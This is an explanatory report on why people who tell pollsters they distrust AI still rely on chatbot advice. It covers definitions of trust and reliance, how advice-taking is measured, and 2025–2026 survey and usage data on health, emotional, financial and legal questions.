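# Stated distrust of AI and actual reliance on its advice

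## What is the difference between trusting AI and relying on it?

Researchers who study how the public takes advice from artificial intelligence (AI) can look at what people say about AI and what they do with it. The two can conflict, even for one person on one day. Suppose a pollster calls a woman in the afternoon and asks how often she can trust AI, and she answers "rarely". That evening she finds a rash on her arm, describes it to a chatbot and, after reading the reply, decides the rash can wait until Monday.

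A chatbot of this kind, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answers typed questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program that developers first train on large amounts of text to predict the next word, then train further to give useful replies. The model writes a new answer each time, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one, so the woman cannot easily tell which she has received.

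She may have contradicted herself, or her answer to the pollster and her behaviour in the evening may concern different things. There is a long-standing case for distinguishing the two.

### An attitude and a behaviour

*Trust Us*, a paper that sets out a simple model of appropriate trust in AI, starts from the two works that researchers in the field cite most often for a definition of trust. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which comes from the study of managers and employees, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which comes from engineering and deals with autopilots, ship navigation and industrial control, defines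 trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she could come to harm.

Lee and See separate trust from reliance using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In the rash example, the woman might believe that chatbots were trained on a lot of medical writing (a belief), expect a decent answer (an attitude), plan to ask (an intention) and then ask (a behaviour). Lee and See place trust at the attitude and reliance at the behaviour. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, which is closer to action than an expectation is, so they place it at the intention. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions by proposing that a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against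 the risk she perceives.

The definitions agree on the main point, that people are exposed to harm by acting, not by holding an attitude or even being willing to take a risk. Trust, taken as an attitude, is the expectation that an adviser will serve you well when you cannot fully check it. Reliance is consulting the adviser and acting on what it says.

Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Lee and See point out that a person may trust a machine but not use it because she has no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. She may also have more confidence in her own judgment. Someone who thinks well of chatbots but has a sister who is a nurse will probably take a medical question to her sister.

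Reliance without trust is the more important case here. Mayer and colleagues list several reasons why one party may cooperate with another it does not trust: it has no alternative, some outside control will punish bad conduct, or little is at stake. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, a 2023 review, describes a physician who relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions, and notes that such reliance can occur with little or no trust. The woman with the rash could similarly rely on the chatbot and still stand by what she told the pollster. It is nine in the evening, the surgery is closed, the chatbot is free, and she thinks the worst outcome is a bad night.

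Some experimental evidence also supports the separation. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites 2003 work by Mary Dzindolet's team, in which participants rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. This is a single result, and the aids were much simpler than a chatbot. Lee and See reviewed many such studies and concluded that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. They argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it.

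Some philosophers hold that nobody can trust a machine at all. They argue, as Scharowski and colleagues summarise, that trust involves accepting that the other party could betray one on purpose, and that people can only rely on objects because objects do not understand anyone's vulnerability and cannot betray it. Mayer and colleagues similarly restrict their definition of trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting by choice. By that definition, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. Whether a chatbot is more like the rain or a colleague is open to dispute, and a user who attributes intentions to it may well trust it in the full sense. The dispute matters less for interpreting surveys than it seems to, because people can have expectations about a machine and report them, whatever philosophers call the attitude.

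### Four degrees of deference

Reliance is also a matter of degree. Lee and See mostly write as if an operator either switches the automation on or leaves it off, but they acknowledge that this is a simplification. With AI that gives advice, and increasingly carries out tasks, the simplification hides too much. Deference means letting the AI's judgment replace one's own, and it has at least four degrees:

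- **Consulting.** The woman describes her rash and reads the reply.
- **Following.** She does what the reply recommends and puts off seeing a doctor.
- **Letting the AI act.** She gives a program access to her accounts, and it books an appointment or orders a cream on her behalf. She can still cancel, provided that she notices.
- **Giving it authority to decide.** The program's output settles the matter without anyone's approval, as when a clinic lets software determine which patients see a doctor that week.

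At each degree she has less opportunity to catch a mistake before it affects her. Mayer and colleagues consider this opportunity so central that they would score monitoring in reverse, as a sign that a person is not taking the risk. By that standard, a woman who asks a chatbot about a rash and then shows her arm to a pharmacist has consulted AI but risked very little. Someone could do this every day and still refuse to let a program decide anything. Saying that a person "relies on AI" is therefore incomplete without specifying the degree.

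### How researchers measure each

Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they have to ask about it. The careful way is to use a scale, a set of related questions whose answers they add up or average. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a 12-item scale of trust in automation from 2000. Opinion pollsters seldom have room for 12 items and often ask only one, about AI in general. Mayer and colleagues argued that, between people, the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "trust them to do what?" A single question about AI has the same problem. A respondent who answers "rarely" might have been thinking of forged videos, hiring software or the companies that build the systems, and not of advice about a rash.

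Surveys can also measure behaviour, for instance by asking whether respondents have used a chatbot for a health question in the past month. The answers are evidence of reliance, but they depend on memory and on what respondents count as AI. Conversation logs, in which chatbot companies record what users type and what the model returns, do not depend on memory. They show which subjects people bring to a chatbot and the words they use. But a log generally ends with the conversation, so it shows whether people consulted a chatbot much better than whether they followed its advice. For example, a company may have a record of a woman's question about a rash but not of whether she went to the doctor.

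Advice experiments fill part of that gap. In the usual design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, a participant makes a first estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice expresses how far she moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose she first guesses that a dental repair will cost $40, the chatbot says $60, and she settles on $55. She has moved $15 of the $20 between her guess and the advice, so the weight is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. It would be 0 if she had stayed at $40 and 1 if she had adopted $60. Occasionally someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it. A final estimate of $35 gives −0.25 and one of $70 gives 1.5. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) follow the common practice of resetting such values to 0 and 1. The weight is undefined when the advice equals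 the first estimate, because the distance between them is zero. A mean weight also doesn't show how individuals responded. A mean of 0.5 could come from a group where everyone moved halfway, or from one where half adopted the advice outright and half ignored it.

When the answer is a choice rather than a number, experimenters count how often participants who at first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. Both formats measure reliance, but published reports often call it trust. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments on whether explaining an AI's output makes people trust it more. In the experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, "trust" was the percentage of cases in which participants followed the AI, and explanations increased it. In the experiment on university admissions, "trust" was a score on a survey scale, and explanations did not change it. These results may not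 conflict, because the experiments used the same word for different measures.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discuss five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answer those five again. The "trust" in the title mostly means how often the adviser persuades participants. The team asks participants separately, in a survey at the end, how much they trusted the adviser.

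### When reliance is too much

A weight of 0.75 measures how far the woman moved toward the advice, but not whether she was right to move. Going from $40 to $55 brought her closer to the dental bill if it comes to $62, but further away if it comes to $41. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, or following it more often than its accuracy warrants, and nobody can establish either without knowing how accurate the advice is. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a malfunctioning automated navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. The crew's behaviour would have looked much the same on a voyage when the system worked.

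For numerical estimates one can calculate how much weight is warranted, under simplifying assumptions. If the woman's errors and the adviser's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, then the weight that minimises her expected squared error is

V(own) ÷ (V(own) + V(advice))

where V is the variance of each party's errors, a measure of how widely they scatter. Two equally good estimators should meet in the middle, at 0.5. That is also the benchmark which Logg and colleagues give for advice from one randomly chosen person, and they note that people typically move only 30 to 35 percent of the way. A weight of 0.75 is exactly right when the adviser's error variance is a third of one's own. It is too high for any worse adviser and too low for any better one.

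Researchers have not settled on a single definition of overreliance for questions with right or wrong answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten use what they call the traditional view, under which a person overrelies whenever she ends up agreeing with wrong advice. Another ten use a stricter test, under which she overrelies only if she began with the right answer and gave it up for the wrong advice. The remaining two assess whether the AI's influence on the final decision did good or harm. Suppose the rash does need a doctor, but the woman had already decided to wait when the chatbot wrongly told her to wait. This is overreliance under the traditional view but not under the stricter test, because the advice did not change her answer. The same behaviour can therefore produce different rates of overreliance in different papers.

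The review also shows two limits of these measures. In all three approaches, a person receives the advice and makes the final decision, so the measures cover consulting and following AI but not higher degrees of deference. Most also assume that the task has a known right answer. Raees and Papangelis observe that the output of generative AI, which includes chatbots, often has no fixed answer to score against. There is none, for example, for the question of whether to leave a marriage. Much of the advice that people now seek from chatbots is of this kind, and overreliance on it may be real but very hard to measure.

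Stated distrust means low trust or concern about AI that a person reports in a survey. Lee and See use "distrust" only for trust that falls short of what a machine can do, which makes it an error by definition. Someone who says she can rarely trust AI may be making that error, or she may be right about the systems she has in mind.

Two other terms describe whether people favor machines or humans, rather than whether their reliance matches the machine's accuracy. Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's advice or judgment over a machine's when the machine's is equally good or better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* to describe forecasters who choose a human over a more accurate statistical formula.

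Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, in which people give advice more weight because they believe it comes from a machine. Logg and colleagues, who named it, test for it by showing everyone the same number and changing only its stated source.

The two tests differ in the direction of their results, but they also measure different behaviour. One measures which adviser people choose, and the other measures how far they adjust an estimate after hearing advice. A person could choose a human adviser over a machine and still move her estimate a long way towards the machine's figure after seeing it.

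With this many measures, disagreement is to be expected, which makes it hard to predict how far people will defer to AI. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly conclude that people will not rely on a system, while those who look only at behaviour may wrongly conclude that people trust it. A forecaster who heard the woman's afternoon answer would expect her to limit her use of AI, while one who saw her evening conversation would expect her to ask again, and perhaps to delegate more to it. When the measures disagree, which should a forecast use, and should it use the same one for asking about a rash as for letting a program decide who sees the doctor?

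## How wary of AI do people say they are?

In March 2026, interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 American adults and asked how much of the time they thought they could "trust the information generated by AI". Seventy-six percent answered "hardly ever" or "only some of the time", and 21 percent answered "most" or "almost all of the time" (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

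Other pollsters ask whether people trust the companies that use AI, expect AI to harm the country, or expect it to harm them personally. Headline writers tend to call a negative answer to any of these questions distrust, although a person can easily answer one negatively and not the others.

### The accuracy of the answers

Two other organisations have asked Americans about AI as a source of information. In November 2025, the research organisation NORC asked 1,090 adults, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). The polling company YouGov asked 1,287 adults in December 2025 how much they trusted AI to make recommendations or provide information. The following spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how much they trusted it to provide accurate information.

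| Poll | Most trusting answer | Second | Third | Least trusting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Almost all of the time, 3% | Most of the time, 18% | Only some of the time, 49% | Hardly ever, 27% |
| NORC, November 2025 | A lot, 5% | Some, 45% | Not much, 31% | None at all, 19% |
| YouGov, December 2025 (a further 23% neutral) | A lot, 5% | Somewhat, 26% | Not much, 19% | Not at all, 22% |
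| YouGov, March–April 2026 | A great deal, 10% | A fair amount, 37% | Not much, 26% | Not at all, 19% |

If the two most trusting answers count as trust, 21, 31, 47 or 50 percent of Americans trust what AI tells them, depending on the poll. The polls were all taken within five months, so opinion probably did not move that much. Most of the spread comes from the middle of the scale. Quinnipiac's summary counts "only some of the time" as low trust, while NORC groups "some trust" with "a lot". Someone who thinks a chatbot is usually right about recipes and often wrong about taxes could honestly give both answers. Answers at the ends of the scale depend less on wording. Between 3 and 10 percent of Americans have great confidence in AI's information, and between 19 and 27 percent have almost none.

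Quinnipiac also asks how often people trust AI's information, so its answers may be closer to estimates of accuracy than to feelings about AI. Two computer scientists at the university have interpreted nearly identical results differently. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's April 2025 release, Brian O'Neill called it "reassuring" that most people trusted AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever. In March 2026, Chetan Jaiswal saw a "contradiction", because 51 percent had used AI to research topics that interested them. O'Neill's interpretation seems at least as plausible, since people who know that a source makes mistakes can use it without contradiction if they check what matters. But Quinnipiac did not report whether people check, and O'Neill himself worried about people using chatbots for research at all, because a chatbot is not designed to judge whether its text is correct.

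Trust also varies with the task, so a single score for "trust in AI" hides large differences. In YouGov's spring poll, 47 percent trusted AI at least a fair amount to give accurate information, but only 32 percent trusted it to make unbiased decisions and 23 percent to make ethical ones. The same respondents used the same scale each time, so the answer wording can't explain the drop. When YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals, 43 percent said it was at least as good at diagnosing medical conditions, and 24 percent said the same about conducting therapy.

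Trust is much higher among people who use AI often. NORC found that 80 percent of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, compared with 56 percent of occasional users and 20 percent of those who never used it. The national figure therefore includes many people who distrust AI and don't use chatbots, so their behavior doesn't conflict with their distrust.

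### The companies

Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 adults in May 2026 and asked, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (full wording in Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026*). Only 27 percent said "a lot" or "some" (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). "Businesses" includes banks that screen loan applications and employers that sort CVs as well as chatbot makers, so the low score is weak evidence about whether respondents expect a chatbot's answers to be right.

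People say they are similarly wary of the AI industry itself. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), published in June, reports the center's February survey of 5,119 adults, in which 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67 percent had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. In a September Quinnipiac University Poll, the second release titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent had not much trust, or none, in the leaders of AI companies.

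In May 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 American adults how much they trusted AI in general. Thirty-six percent said not at all and 27 percent said a little. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) combines these groups and reports that 63 percent "distrust AI", though the second group said they trusted it a little.

Morning Consult also tracks individual brands by asking whether people trust each one to do the right thing. In the United States, the share who trust ChatGPT was 18 points higher than the share who do not. Part of the gap between this result and the general question comes from the format. On average, 58 percent of respondents had no opinion of a given AI brand, whereas the four answers to the general question add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for undecided respondents.

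Another of Laughlin's results may better explain why people who say they distrust AI still use it. Morning Consult asked whom people trusted to use AI responsibly. Respondents rated themselves at plus 16, their families at plus 7, AI companies at minus 14 and the federal government at minus 28. Someone with those views could tell a pollster that AI is in the wrong hands and still ask a chatbot about a rash without much inconsistency.

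### Society and one's own life

The best-known question about AI's wider effects asks how its "increased use" in daily life makes people feel. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. People can be concerned in this sense without doubting AI's answers. Someone whose job is answering questions, for example, might be concerned because she expects a chatbot to be right nearly every time.

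*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares this result with four other American surveys, all based on random samples. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey, but the share of positive answers depended on the options offered. Pew and Gallup offer a middle answer, and in each survey only 9 percent chose the positive one. Quinnipiac offers no middle answer, and 34 percent said AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives. Roser excluded polls of people who sign up for online panels, because such samples can be badly biased. YouGov and Morning Consult use such panels, so their exact percentages deserve somewhat less weight than the differences between questions within the same poll.

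Respondents to the same poll usually expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40 percent thought AI's effect on society over the next 20 years would be negative and 16 percent positive. For the effect on themselves, the figures were 31 and 23 percent. In YouGov's spring poll, respondents were more negative than positive about AI's effect on society, by 46 to 31 percent, but slightly more positive than negative about its effect on their own lives, by 31 to 28 percent.

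In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but 30 percent of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

Many Americans are still uneasy about AI's effect on their own lives. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more good and more harm from AI in daily life, 55 percent chose harm. Pew also let respondents say that the personal effect would be equally good and bad, or that they were not sure, and 46 percent chose one of those answers. Many people seem to lean only weakly towards pessimism.

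People are more positive about their experience with AI so far. In the same Pew survey, 30 percent of all adults said that using chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent said it hurt. Since 49 percent of adults use chatbots, roughly six in ten users report that benefit.

Opinions of AI in health care vary with the question asked. YouGov's December respondents trusted AI less in health care than in most industries: 23 percent trusted it and 46 percent did not. Among the sectors for which YouGov gives figures, only finance was lower, at 19 and 48 percent. Yet when Morning Consult asked whether AI would make each of 11 areas of life better or worse over five years, health care had the best net score, at plus 14 points. People can expect AI to improve medicine and still not want it to handle their own case. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports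 a similar result for science. More Americans agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person (45 percent) than worse (35 percent), but 70 percent also expected harmful unintended outcomes.

Even answers about AI's threat to humanity depend on the question. In September, 73 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In May, when Morning Consult listed statements about AI companies, only 20 percent agreed that there was a real risk of the companies' products ending human civilisation. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

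### Letting AI work alone

People express the most wariness when a question takes the human out of the process. In a separate December survey of 1,187 Americans, YouGov asked about trusting AI to "go beyond providing information and make decisions and/or take actions". Eighteen percent trusted it at least somewhat, and 53 percent did not. Sixty-eight percent chose acting on their behalf without their reviewing each action from a list of things they would never trust AI to do. The woman with the rash could agree with them and still let a program fill in an appointment request, if she read it through before sending it.

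Quinnipiac's question about medical scans comes closest to a test of algorithm aversion. Interviewers asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading scans, and then asked whether they would rather rely on the AI alone, a human alone, or both. Eighty-one percent chose both, 14 percent only the human, and 3 percent only the AI.

O'Neill took this as a sign of the lack of trust he saw throughout the poll, but only the 14 percent who would discard the more accurate reader fit the definition of algorithm aversion. The 81 percent would keep it, and they may have good reason to want a second reader, because two readers who make different mistakes can sometimes do better together than the more accurate one alone. Quinnipiac did not ask what should happen when the doctor and the AI disagree, so the 81 percent may differ greatly in how much they would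 defer to the AI. Some may want a doctor who can overrule it, and others a doctor who explains its conclusion.

### Change over time

Americans' concern about AI rose sharply in 2023 and then leveled off, while chatbot use kept growing. In Pew's surveys, 37 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share reached 52 percent by August 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Over roughly the same period, Gottfried and colleagues report, the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026, and the share who use any chatbot rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent. Pew changed the wording of the chatbot question in between, but the older version counted anyone who had ever tried one, so the change probably did not create the rise.

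Trust in AI's information has also barely moved in the one series that repeats the question. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's trend tables (2026), 22 percent of respondents said they trusted it most or almost all of the time in April 2025, and 21 percent did in March 2026. The share who volunteered that they had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 percent, though part of the fall may be because Quinnipiac changed some of the activities it read out to respondents.

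Expectations of harm rose much more. Between the same two polls, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent, while the share expecting more good fell by four points and the share with no opinion fell by seven. On balance, more of the increase came from people who previously had no opinion than from people who had expected more good. By September the share expecting more harm was 53 percent, about the same as in March.

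Gallup's surveys show attitudes toward AI worsening after two years of improvement. The share of people who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21 to 31 percent, then fell to 27 percent. Adults under 30 account for much of the decline in attitudes. Among them, the share who said AI does more harm than good rose 11 points in a year to 47 percent, and the share with at least some trust in businesses fell from 30 to 20 percent.

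Results from the autumn of 2026 are mixed. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans said so in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, almost the same as the 63 percent in Pew's February survey. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found 46 percent favourable to AI and 45 percent unfavourable in early October, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month earlier. A one-month change may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that opinion will keep souring as it did in early 2026.

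### Other countries

The largest international survey avoids some of the confusion about which kind of AI respondents have in mind. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They randomly assigned each respondent to answer questions about generative AI, AI in health care, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general, after reading a description of how it works. The study's press release, which The New Times reprinted as *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, reports that 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems and 66 percent used AI regularly. "Willing to trust" is close to trust as Mayer and colleagues define it.

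Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, also found more people concerned than excited. But trust in particular products varies widely between countries. Laughlin reports ChatGPT's net trust in 28 countries, including plus 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 60 in Vietnam and 56 in Brazil, but only 11 in the United Kingdom, 7 in Australia and 3 in Canada. The American figure of 18 looks high beside the domestic polls but is low by world standards.

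Laughlin concludes that distrust is concentrated almost entirely in the rich English-speaking countries. The group seems to be wider than that, since Sweden and the Netherlands, at about 10 points each, rank below the United Kingdom in his figures.

The relation between trust and use also varies by country. In Japan, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each gained nearly 16 percentage points in share of users between April 2025 and April 2026, and trust in both rose. Americans also reported using chatbots more, but their net trust in ChatGPT fell by 1.4 points over the same year, while their net trust in Gemini rose by 6.

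## How often do people ask AI about health, law, money and their feelings?

Surveys mostly count people, while conversation logs mostly count messages, so the same habit can look common in a survey and rare in the logs. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), a policy paper that draws on ChatGPT's logs, gives both counts. Just over 5 percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health care, but one in four of its roughly 800 million regular users asks about it in a given week. The shares differ because the one in four includes people who ask a single health question among many other messages that week.

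Both counts measure asking, which is the lowest degree of deference. Some people who ask then check the answer, and some act on it with or without checking. Researchers know much more about asking than about checking or acting on the answer.

### Health

Health has the best survey data. Between late February and early March 2026, KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults and found that 32 percent had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Twenty-nine percent had asked about physical health and 16 percent about mental health. Many more had consulted a health professional (80 percent) or a search engine (68 percent). Search engines now often summarise their results with AI, so some of the people who used one probably read AI health advice without asking for it.

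Most people wanted information. Twenty-seven percent of adults had looked up symptoms or conditions, 19 percent had asked for an explanation of test results or a diagnosis, and 19 percent had compared treatments. Sixteen percent had asked for help deciding whether to see a doctor, as the woman with the rash did. That is probably the riskiest of these questions, because a wrong answer can keep someone from seeing a doctor, who is best placed to correct it.

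KFF's next poll, of 2,480 adults in May, asked how often people use AI for health information. In June, KFF (2026) reported that 29 percent do so at least once a month, up from 17 percent two years earlier. KFF's question-by-question results (2026) show where the growth came from:

| Uses AI tools or chatbots for health information | June 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6% | 7% |
| At least once a week | 7% | 13% |
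| At least once a month | 4% | 9% |
| Occasionally | 19% | 31% |
| Never | 63% | 41% |

Few people ask a chatbot about their health every day, and daily use hardly changed. The biggest increase was among people who ask occasionally.

If everyone in the table who did not answer "never" counts as a user, about 59 percent of adults use AI for health, nearly twice the 32 percent who told KFF in March that they had done so in the past year. Use can't have grown that much in three months. The gap more likely comes from the wording, since "occasionally" also fits a person who tried it once, two years ago. OpenAI's own survey found that three in five American adults had used AI for their health in the past three months, but OpenAI sells a chatbot and argues in its paper for wider use of AI in medicine. The 32 percent is the safer estimate of how many people remember asking within a year. The June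 poll is better for measuring the trend, because KFF asked the public the same question twice.

#### Why people ask

In March, KFF asked users for their reasons. Sixty-five percent said wanting quick information was a major reason, 41 percent wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36 percent felt more comfortable asking in private. Twenty-eight percent had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone.

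Cost and access are less common reasons overall, but some groups cite them much more often. Nineteen percent of users said a major reason for using AI was that they could not afford a health care provider, and 18 percent said it was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Lack of a provider or appointment was a major reason for 38 percent of users under 30, compared with 6 percent of those 50 and older. Thirty-two percent of users with household incomes below $40,000 cited cost.

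Only 18 percent said a major reason they used AI was that its information was as reliable as a provider's, though another 47 percent called this a minor reason. This is consistent with people relying on AI without trusting it much, but doesn't prove it, because even someone in a hurry must expect AI's answer to be better than no answer.

Raynes and Maese report similar motives in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, based on a survey of more than 5,500 adults that Gallup and its partner West Health ran in late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 59 percent had used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56 percent afterwards. Twenty-one percent had turned to it because a provider had once dismissed or ignored them. Fourteen percent said they were unable to pay for a visit, while about three in ten, according to PBS, did not want to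 pay for one. Some people who cited cost could therefore have seen a doctor but judged the question not worth the fee.

PBS also reports that about four in ten wanted help outside normal business hours. In OpenAI's logs, seven in ten American health conversations took place outside the hours of 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. This is weaker evidence of demand for after-hours help than it seems, because people would send most of their health questions outside clinic hours even if they paid no attention to when clinics open. If clinics keep those hours from Monday to Friday, they are closed for 73 percent of the week, and for about 60 percent of the waking hours of a person who sleeps eight hours a night.

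KFF found that 77 percent of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Yet 41 percent of those who had used AI for health, or 13 percent of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or a doctor's notes. Of those who had uploaded such information, 65 percent were concerned about privacy themselves, though only a quarter were "very concerned".

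#### Checking and acting

In KFF's March poll, 58 percent of users who asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42 percent of those who asked about their mental health saw a mental health professional. KFF did not ask whether they went to check what AI had told them. Some may already have had appointments, and some who did not follow up may have asked only about something minor, such as how long a cold lasts. More worrying, 21 percent of all adults under 30 asked AI about their physical health and did not follow up, about twice the share among older adults. Younger users were also the most likely to say they had no provider.

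KFF asked only social media users about verifying health information, though its June summary suggests that few people who use AI or social media for health take steps to validate what they find. Thirty-six percent of the social media users follow up with a professional every time or most of the time. For AI, the poll asked instead whether people are confident that they can tell true health information from false. Fifty-six percent were, including 14 percent who were very confident. Among those who use AI for health at least monthly, 69 percent were confident. This confidence might reflect skill, or it might be a reason for not checking.

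Raynes and Maese come closest to measuring whether people act on AI's advice. Among recent users, 14 percent said that AI's information or advice had led them to skip a healthcare visit in the past 30 days. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives the full question, which asks about "a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen", so the answers depend on people's guesses about what they would have done without AI. The question also does not separate visits people could safely skip from those they needed.

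Raynes and Maese project the result to 14 million adults. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that a quarter of adults have ever used AI for health, since 14% of that quarter would be about 9 million. But West Health-Gallup asked 2,407 people the question, well over a quarter of the sample, so the projection may be based on a broader definition of use that includes AI summaries in search results. By either estimate, several million Americans say they have done in the past month what the woman with the rash did.

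### Emotional support

KFF's 16 percent counts people who sought information or advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing, so it is a fairly strict figure for emotional support. Eleven percent of adults had asked for advice or coping skills, and 9 percent had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion. Twenty-eight percent of adults under 30 had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 8 percent of those 50 and older. Thirty percent of uninsured adults had asked, compared with 14 percent of insured adults, although the uninsured also tend to be younger.

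The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, found that a third of UK adults have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. That is twice KFF's figure, but it includes people who chat with AI for company and don't want advice, so it doesn't show that British people rely on chatbots more than Americans do.

Emotional conversations look rare in chatbot logs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of what people send to a chatbot, put 1.9 percent of messages under relationships and personal reflection and 0.4 percent under games and role play. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a similar result the same year. According to BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship*, people sought emotional support or personal advice in 2.9 percent of Claude conversations, and companionship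 and role play together made up less than 0.5 percent. Anthropic also found that users who wanted advice about other people were often at a turning point, such as a career move or trouble in a romantic relationship.

These shares contradict a 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders that put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and Chatterji and colleagues think this made the ranking unrepresentative. They are probably right, since people are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed their grammar.

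By June 2025, ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day, nearly six times as many as a year before. If 1.9 percent of those dealt with relationships and personal reflection, that is about 50 million a day. The 1.9 percent may be too low, because the researchers gave each message a single category. A request for help wording a message to an estranged brother might well be counted as personal writing, and a message from someone who can't sleep for worry might be counted under "Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care".

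### Money

The highest figure for money comes from Lloyds, a British bank, which estimates that over half of UK adults use AI for financial advice, including guidance on cryptocurrency (Greenberg, *Brits Turn to AI Chatbots for Financial Advice*). "Financial advice" can mean anything from how a savings account works to which coin to buy, and only the latter is likely to lose anyone much money. The estimate is therefore best read as an upper bound on how many people seek consequential advice about money.

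*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) asked ChatGPT users which subjects they discuss with it. Forty-seven percent had used it for health and wellness advice, 35.3 percent for personal finances, 26.7 percent for mental health support and 12.7 percent for legal guidance. The same respondents expressed clear reservations about chatbot privacy.

These are shares of ChatGPT users, so the shares of the whole population must be lower. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44 percent of American adults use ChatGPT, which allows a rough conversion. If American users resemble the respondents, about 16 percent of adults have asked ChatGPT about their finances (0.353 × 0.44) and about 6 percent have asked it for legal guidance. The same calculation gives 21 percent for health and 12 percent for mental health. KFF's poll, which covered all AI tools, found 29 percent for physical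 health and 16 percent for mental health, so the two estimates that can be checked against another poll are both about a quarter too low. The estimates for money and law are probably low as well, but they should be right to within a factor of two.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed to about 639,000 from unique users. In about 6 percent of those, people asked what they themselves should do, such as whether to take a job. This count excludes requests for facts or general opinions. Of these requests for guidance, 27 percent concerned health and wellness, 26 percent careers, 12 percent relationships and 11 percent personal finance.

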